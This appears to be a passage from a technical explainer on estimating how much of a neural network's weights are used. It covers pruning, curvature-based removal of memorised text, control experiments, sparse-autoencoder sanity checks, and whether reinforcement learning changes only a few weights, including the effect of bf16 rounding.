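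The researchers considered whether the in-context tasks were too easy, and repeated the linear test with eight numbers per example instead of four. The models tolerated 80 per cent sparsity, up from 60. This seems to refute the idea that harder tasks always break sooner, but the intact models could barely learn the harder version. Guessing between two possible labels gives 50 per cent accuracy, so if a model originally scored 52 per cent, it could lose the ability completely and still pass.

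Pruning improved OPT-30B's score on the test with made-up answers by up to 9.7 per cent. This may be because a model that has forgotten the true answer is more likely to follow the passage, so a high score may partly reflect forgetting.

The limits also depend on the model and the method. With Wanda, they were 30 per cent for recalling TriviaQA facts, 40 per cent for answering with the passage, and 50 per cent for the linear rule. In Pythia-12B, an older model, they were 20, 30 and 50 per cent. The order of the three tasks was the same each time, so it is more likely than the percentages to hold in current models.

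### Directions that matter for few inputs

Removing weight directions instead of single weights can also hide rare uses. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every input, and another has a curvature of 100 on one input in 10,000 and zero on the rest. A ranking by average curvature would put the second direction, at 0.01, far below the first, at 1, even though the network depends heavily on the second direction for those rare inputs.

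Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the curvature of the loss to look for memorised text. Each memorised passage has sharp curvature, but in different directions from the others, so those directions look flat when curvature is averaged over many inputs. Mechanisms that many inputs share have higher average curvature.

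They worked with OLMo-2 7B, a language model from 2024. To estimate curvature, they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and calculated two matrices for each weight matrix W. A describes how the incoming activations vary together, and G does the same for the gradients on the output side. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, the direction uvᵀ has a curvature of approximately

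λ × μ.

Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60 per cent of the total curvature, and removed the part of W that lay along the remaining directions. They edited the gate and up matrices this way in three of the model's 32 layers.

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
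| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The share of a set of memorised training passages that the model recited fell from 99.9 per cent to 3.4 per cent. Its perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, or by 0.18 nats. Accuracy seemed to fall most on rarer facts. It fell by 78 per cent for a company's chief executive but hardly changed for a country's largest city. The researchers could order the facts by frequency only roughly, using data from an earlier OLMo model.

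Exact recitation is a strict test because the model had to produce 48 tokens in a row without an error. If each token had a 95 per cent chance of being right, the model would succeed only 8.5 per cent of the time. But even when the researchers accepted passages that differed from the original by up to a quarter, it succeeded on only 8.8 per cent. One wrong token can cause more errors later in the passage, which may explain some of these failures.

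They also chose the layers by checking which edits suppressed memorised passages, so a large effect on such passages is unsurprising. Better evidence comes from historical quotations that they had not used to choose the layers, where recitation fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent.

The edited model kept only part of its reasoning ability. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent. In one case, it reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on counting objects fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent, while its score on true-or-false logic rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent.

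These results are also relevant to whether performance on hard tasks is simply easier to disrupt. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which zeroes individual weights chosen to disrupt memorised passages while preserving other text. The two edits did similar damage on average but harmed different tasks.

| | Original | Low-curvature directions removed | BalancedSubnet |
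|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Recalling facts (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| Judging statements about sport | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The two edits harmed different tasks, but they should have harmed the same ones if slack alone determined which tasks failed. What a model loses therefore depends on which weights or directions we remove, as Yin and colleagues claim, although neither edit selected weights for being small.

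Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the memorised text, which may return after further training. They also caution that rarely used directions could be part of precise mechanisms, such as one for addition, instead of memorised answers. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (October 2026) studies image generators and measures curvature with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. This curvature helped show when a model had begun to memorise its training images, but not how often it would copy a particular image.

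### Which images suffer first

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for the examples that pruning affects most. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of sparsity and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. An image counted as affected if the two groups' most common answers differed. A class counted as affected if its accuracy changed significantly relative to the overall accuracy. The table shows the results for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

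| Change to the network | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

The results at 30 per cent sparsity are weak evidence of harm. The significance test has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, so we would expect about 50 classes to appear affected by chance. Rounding to 16 bits hardly changed the accuracy but affected more images than 30 per cent sparsity did, which suggests that many of the 1,819 images affected at that sparsity reflect random differences between the groups of networks. At 90 per cent sparsity, the numbers of affected classes and images are far too high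 to be explained by chance.

Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation harms classes more evenly than pruning does, because 8-bit rounding affected far fewer classes than 90 per cent sparsity. But when the quantised and pruned networks had the same accuracy, 76.46 per cent, 8-bit rounding affected more classes than pruning did.

The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8 per cent of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.8 per cent of all test images. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to examine 1,230 images. Among the affected images, 20 per cent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of the others, and 59 per cent showed several objects, compared with 40 per cent. A changed answer is therefore not always a mistake, and researchers need to check the labels before treating these images as evidence of lost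 ability.

### Changed inputs

A pruned network can match the original on ordinary test images but do worse than it on damaged ones. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) defined a network's prune potential as the largest share of its weights they could remove, with retraining, without raising its error by more than half a percentage point. They measured it on ordinary images and on images with noise, blur, bad weather or digital distortion. For each kind of image, they compared the pruned network with the unpruned one, which controls for damaged images being harder for any network.

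Subtracting the prune potential from 100 per cent gives an upper limit on the share of weights needed.

| Network | Training images | Ordinary images | Damaged images, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 15.1% | 33.3% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 2.0% | 19.1% |
| WRN16-8 | CIFAR-10 | 2.0% | 4.3% |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 14.2% | 36.4% |

VGG16 and WRN16-8 seem to need the same share of their weights on ordinary images, but on damaged images VGG16 needs over four times the share that WRN16-8 does. These are averages, and individual results vary more. For some kinds of noise, the prune potential of ResNet20 was close to zero, meaning that almost any pruning pushed its error past the tolerance, even though people could still recognise the noisy images easily.

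The pruned networks classified images in partly the same way as the original network. When Liebenwein and colleagues kept only the 10 per cent of pixels that mattered most to the original network, its pruned versions could still classify the images confidently, but a separately trained network could not.

Adding nine kinds of damage to the training and retraining images restored much of the prune potential, even for some kinds of damage the networks had not seen. Other weights could therefore also provide the robustness lost in pruning. For some unseen kinds, though, the prune potential remained low or varied greatly between runs. Liebenwein and colleagues advise against pruning at all if the inputs may change unexpectedly after deployment.

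These image classifiers are small and old by current standards, so the percentages don't apply to recent models. The experiment would be worth repeating on a recent language model, using misspellings, unusual formats and less common languages instead of blur and noise.

### Measuring the used fraction against breadth

Researchers can reduce the risk of missing rare uses by planning the tests before they prune:

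1. List the behaviours that the estimate should cover. For a language model, these could include ordinary text, common and rare facts, arithmetic, logic, code, less common languages, memorised passages and learning from examples in the prompt.
2. Give each behaviour its own test, with enough examples whether or not it is common. If pruning changes whether an answer is right on 10 per cent of questions, 4,000 questions give a margin of error of about one percentage point.
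3. Set a tolerance for each test, measured from the score that guessing would give. If a model scores 60 per cent and guessing gives 25, a tolerance of 5 per cent allows a drop of 1.75 points.
4. Prune the network to several levels, and run every test on the same pruned network at each level.

To find rare cases, researchers can count how often each fact appears in the training text, if it is public, and sample equally from common, uncommon and very rare facts. They can also use examples that a network repeatedly learned and forgot during training. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, found that networks forget some examples often and others never, and that these groups are similar across network designs. They did not test whether pruning harms the often-forgotten examples first.

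Hooker and colleagues found affected examples directly by comparing pruned and unpruned networks. But if examples are chosen because one pruned network fails on them, that network's score will look worse than it should. Researchers should use one group of pruned networks to find the examples and another to measure the damage.

The result is a curve showing, for each number of behaviours k, the smallest share of weights with which a single pruned network passes the first k tests. The same network must pass all k tests because a set of weights that suffices for arithmetic may overlap very little with one that suffices for facts. If each set contains 30 per cent of the weights, the two together contain between 30 and 60 per cent.

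Jin and colleagues' results are enough to draw such a curve. SparseGPT removed weights without using the tests, so all eight tests apply to the same pruned networks.

| Tests that the models pass together | Weights kept |
|---|---|
| Decision trees and made-up answers | 30% |
| Also linear rules, small neural networks and NaturalQuestions with a passage | 40% |
| Also TriviaQA with a passage | 50% |
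| Also WebQuestions from memory | 60% |
| Also TriviaQA from memory | 70% |

The true curve can never fall as we add tests, because a network that passes all of them also passes any subset of them. How soon it rises depends on the order of the tests, which here runs from the least to the most demanding. Researchers should fix the order in advance, for example from common behaviours to rare ones, or average over many random orders. If a curve levels off over many varied tests, further tests may not change the estimate much. The curve here is still rising at the eighth test, so a ninth could require more than 70 per cent of the weights.

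## Controls, and how to judge a published figure

Even an estimate that covers many tasks can mislead if the same method gives much the same percentage for a network that has learned nothing. Biologists met this problem when yeast cells copied almost all of a stretch of meaningless DNA into RNA. Three controls help to detect it in neural networks:

- **An untrained network** still has the random weights it started with. It shows what the design of the network and the inputs produce without any learning.
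- **A shuffled network** has its trained weights rearranged at random within each matrix. This keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys the pattern that training gave them.
- **A random mask** removes the same share of each layer's weights as the pruning method did, but picks them by chance.

The expected result for an untrained network depends on the criterion. In a layer of ReLU neurons with random weights and no biases, each neuron's sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so nearly every neuron fires at least once on varied inputs. Finding that every neuron in a trained network is active is therefore no evidence that training gave them all a function. The smallest set of weights that preserves an untrained language model's loss should be nearly empty, because the model predicts no better than one with all its weights deleted. A measure that compares outputs before and after removal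 could count most of the weights as needed, because deleting them changes the output, even though that output is useless.

### Good subnetworks among random weights

Searching for a subnetwork can solve a task without any change to the weights. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2020), summarised by Schoots and colleagues, Ramanujan and colleagues left the weights of small image classifiers at their random starting values and searched only for which ones to keep. Some of the resulting subnetworks classified colour photographs with fair accuracy. The best kept about half of the weights, and others that kept 30 to 70 per cent also did well.

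Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that keeping half the weights works best simply because it gives the most subnetworks to choose from. There are about 10²⁹ ways to keep 50 weights out of 100, but only about 2 × 10¹³ ways to keep ten. Schoots and colleagues point out that the experiment shows that good subnetworks exist, but not how common they are at each size. The 50 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many weights the task requires.

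This result weakens any claim based on a search that uses the task's correct answers. Suppose such a search on a trained network finds a subnetwork that scores 85 per cent, where guessing would score 10. If the same search on an untrained copy reaches 60 per cent, the search alone could explain 50 of the 75 points above guessing. Magnitude pruning is much less vulnerable because it doesn't use the answers to choose which weights to keep.

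### Random masks

A random mask has to keep the same fraction of each layer's parameters as the pruning method does. If the method keeps 60 per cent of a small first layer and 5 per cent of a large middle one, a random mask that keeps 10 per cent of every layer may fail just because it removes too much of the first layer.

Some methods choose which weights to remove before training begins. For several of these, researchers have found that random masks with the same density in each layer do about as well after training. Such methods may find good densities for the layers, but they don't identify which individual weights matter.

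The choice of which weights to remove matters much more in a trained network that is not retrained after pruning. Retraining can shrink the difference between pruning methods, as it did between magnitude pruning and SparseGPT in Llama 2 7B. A comparison that allows retraining should therefore include a random mask.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Sparse autoencoders can find features that look meaningful in a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on several random versions of the same models. One version had the weights from before training. In another, each matrix held random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained weights, which is similar to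 shuffling them. They also fed fresh random noise into the trained model in place of each token.

A language model then wrote an explanation of each feature and used it to judge whether marks in new passages showed where the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for noise were close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly, so the control's results do not always match those of the trained model.

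A random transformer can produce such features because it still responds similarly to the same token each time. In one untrained model, a feature responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about sports shoes or equipment for practising tasks. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. Entropy increased in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones.

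The number of features with a good explanation is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Experiments that remove a feature and find a rise in loss are less affected by this problem, because a random transformer's predictions are already useless. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. One version fixed the features' directions at random values, another kept the directions close to random starting values, and a third randomly set and fixed what made each feature respond. They tested these versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B.

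| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of these versions are less random than they sound. In the version that kept directions close to their starting values, each direction could still turn by 37 degrees, so one that started at right angles to a real feature could end up 53 degrees from it, with a cosine similarity of 0.6. The versions with completely fixed parts are stricter controls, and Korznikov and colleagues found that they also remained competitive.

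Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent, nearly all common ones. A count of the features found in a real model could likewise miss most of the rare ones.

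### Repeating the estimate

A measure can pass all these controls and still give different figures from one training run to the next. Schoots and colleagues trained their digit classifiers from ten sets of starting weights and with five divisions of the data. The core's average share of the weights fell from 43.3 to 39.0 per cent when they doubled the standard width, but the standard deviations, 4.6 and 5.7 points, were both larger than that drop.

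Suppose they had trained only one network of each width. The difference between the two would average 4.3 points, with a standard deviation of

√(4.6² + 5.7²) = 7.3 points.

If the results are normally distributed, the wider network would have had the larger share in about 28 per cent of such experiments, leading the researchers to the opposite conclusion about width.

Four kinds of repetition are useful:

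- Train the network again from other random starting weights. If this would take too much computation, the estimate applies only to the network tested.
- Choose the weights to remove using other calibration data.
- Use several tolerances.
- Test the result on inputs that played no part in choosing the weights.

Suppose five samples of calibration text give sufficient sets ranging from 52 to 61 per cent of a network's weights at a tolerance of 0.05 nats, and from 35 to 43 per cent at 0.2 nats. The report should give the two ranges separately, not merge them into 35–61 per cent. More data would not narrow the merged range, because the tolerance is a choice.

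Each of these figures is also an upper limit on the share of weights the same network needs, so at the stricter tolerance it needs at most 52 per cent, even though the average is 56. Before reporting the 52 per cent figure, the researcher should test that set of weights again on fresh text, since the smallest of five sets may have passed by luck.

### An audit: does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

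Reinforcement learning improves a language model by rewarding its better answers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this training and reported that it changed 5 to 30 per cent of their weights. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied answers, changed 85 to 94 per cent. The paper called the weights that reinforcement learning left unchanged "effectively inert".

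A weight that training leaves unchanged can still be in use. If training turns 3x₁ + x₂ into 3x₁ + 1.1x₂, only one weight has changed, but the model needs both. Mukherjee and colleagues note that changing only a few weights does not make the final model sparse. At most, their figure shows where the model stores what reinforcement learning added, and the new ability may still depend on all the old weights.

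The result also depends on whether one counts weights or directions. Few weights changed, but the changes covered more than 99 per cent of the independent directions in an average matrix. A small share of the weights is enough to do this. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix alters 0.02 per cent of its weights and covers every direction.

To test whether training only the weights that had changed was enough, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training with all the others frozen. With each of two training methods, the new model did at least as well as the fully trained one on every test. The two models also had the same values for 94.0 per cent of their weights with one method and 90.5 per cent with the other. Most of this agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights are ones that full training also left unchanged. If those make up 80 per cent of the total,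 only the other 20 per cent could differ. Matches among these would account for the remaining 14 and 10.5 percentage points, which is 70 per cent and just over half of the weights that could differ.

This experiment compared the chosen weights with full training, but a random mask of the same density would better test whether those weights were special. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared different masks. Training only small weights away from each matrix's dominant directions gave results close to full training, while training only the weights that mattered most to those directions did much worse. The choice of weights therefore seems to matter, although this doesn't show that the rest are inert.

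#### The tolerance

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. In an appendix, they show how the share of changed weights depends on this tolerance.

| Model and training method | Changed, tolerance 0.00001 | Changed, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 4.0% | 28.2% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, SimPO | 10.9% | 40.6% |
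| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 19.2% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 31.5% | 31.9% |

A fixed tolerance is much looser for small weights. A change of 0.00001 is 1 per cent of a weight of 0.001, but only 0.01 per cent of a weight of 0.1. Zhu and colleagues instead used a relative tolerance so small that it effectively tests whether the stored numbers are identical. In 12 models trained with reinforcement learning, between 8 and 64 per cent of the weights had changed. The original range of 5 to 30 per cent therefore doesn't hold in general.

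#### How small an update disappears

Even an exact comparison of stored numbers can miss changes, because of rounding. Language models often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the spacing near a weight w as

u = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. An update smaller than u/2 rounds back to the old value.

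A stored weight of about 0.02002 lies between 1/64 (0.015625) and 1/32, where the spacing between stored values is 0.015625/128, or 0.000122, so the next value up is about 0.02014. An update must be larger than half the spacing, 0.000061, to change the stored number. In reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 0.000003, a typical update is about the same size as the learning rate, which is 20 times too small to change this weight.

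If training adds each small update directly to the 16-bit weight, the weight never changes. More often, training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weight and rounds it to 16 bits to run the model. The small updates then add up in the master copy, and the 21st in the same direction changes the 16-bit weight.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and weight changes in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99 per cent of the weights had non-zero gradients, yet about 99 per cent of the 16-bit weights stayed the same. Most of the unchanged weights therefore had non-zero gradients.

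Experiments that change the precision or the learning rate support this explanation. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that updates to a 32-bit master copy can change every weight. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Miahi and Belilovsky cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely in 32 bits also removed it. Reinforcement learning also typically uses lower learning rates than supervised fine-tuning, which confounds the comparison between them.

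Changes too small to appear in the 16-bit weights can still affect accuracy in combination. In one experiment by Gao and Gao, a single training step raised a 32-bit model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17 to 84 per cent, while its copy rounded to 16 bits stayed at 19 per cent for three steps. The experiment was small, and such a large gain from one step needs to be replicated. These changes can also lower accuracy. In some other runs, the 32-bit model scored 12 to 50 points below its 16-bit copy.

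#### What rounding leaves unexplained

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because small updates add up in the 32-bit master copy. They found that visible changes fell in similar rows and columns of the matrices across five training runs, which suggests that some weights do move less than others overall. But an "unchanged" weight can still have moved by up to 0.4 per cent of its size.

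Mukherjee and colleagues also compared two runs with different random seeds. About 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. They calculated the chance figure as if every weight were equally likely to change, but rounding makes small weights more likely to change, and both runs start from the same weights.

Suppose 40 per cent of the weights are small and each has a 75 per cent chance of changing, while the rest have a 10 per cent chance. Then 36 per cent change in each run, and the expected overlap is

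(0.4 × 0.75² + 0.6 × 0.10²) / 0.36 = 64 per cent.

This is higher than the observed overlap, even though the weights that change within each group are picked purely at random. A fair random mask would therefore have to match both the sizes of the changed weights and their density in each layer.

The audit supports only the claim that reinforcement learning, as researchers usually run it, leaves many stored 16-bit weights unchanged, and more than supervised fine-tuning does. None of these experiments measures how many weights the resulting model uses.

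### Questions for any published fraction

- Does the source state all six choices, from the criterion for "used" to the replacement value?
- Does the measured property, such as firing, changing or having a clear explanation, show that the network needs the part?
- What does the same method give for an untrained or shuffled network?
- Does a random mask with the same density in each layer do as well?
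- Did the search use the correct answers, and did the remaining weights change afterwards?
- Is the figure an upper limit, a lower limit or an estimate, and how much does it vary with the seed, calibration data and tolerance?
- Could the number format, learning rate or sample size have produced the figure?
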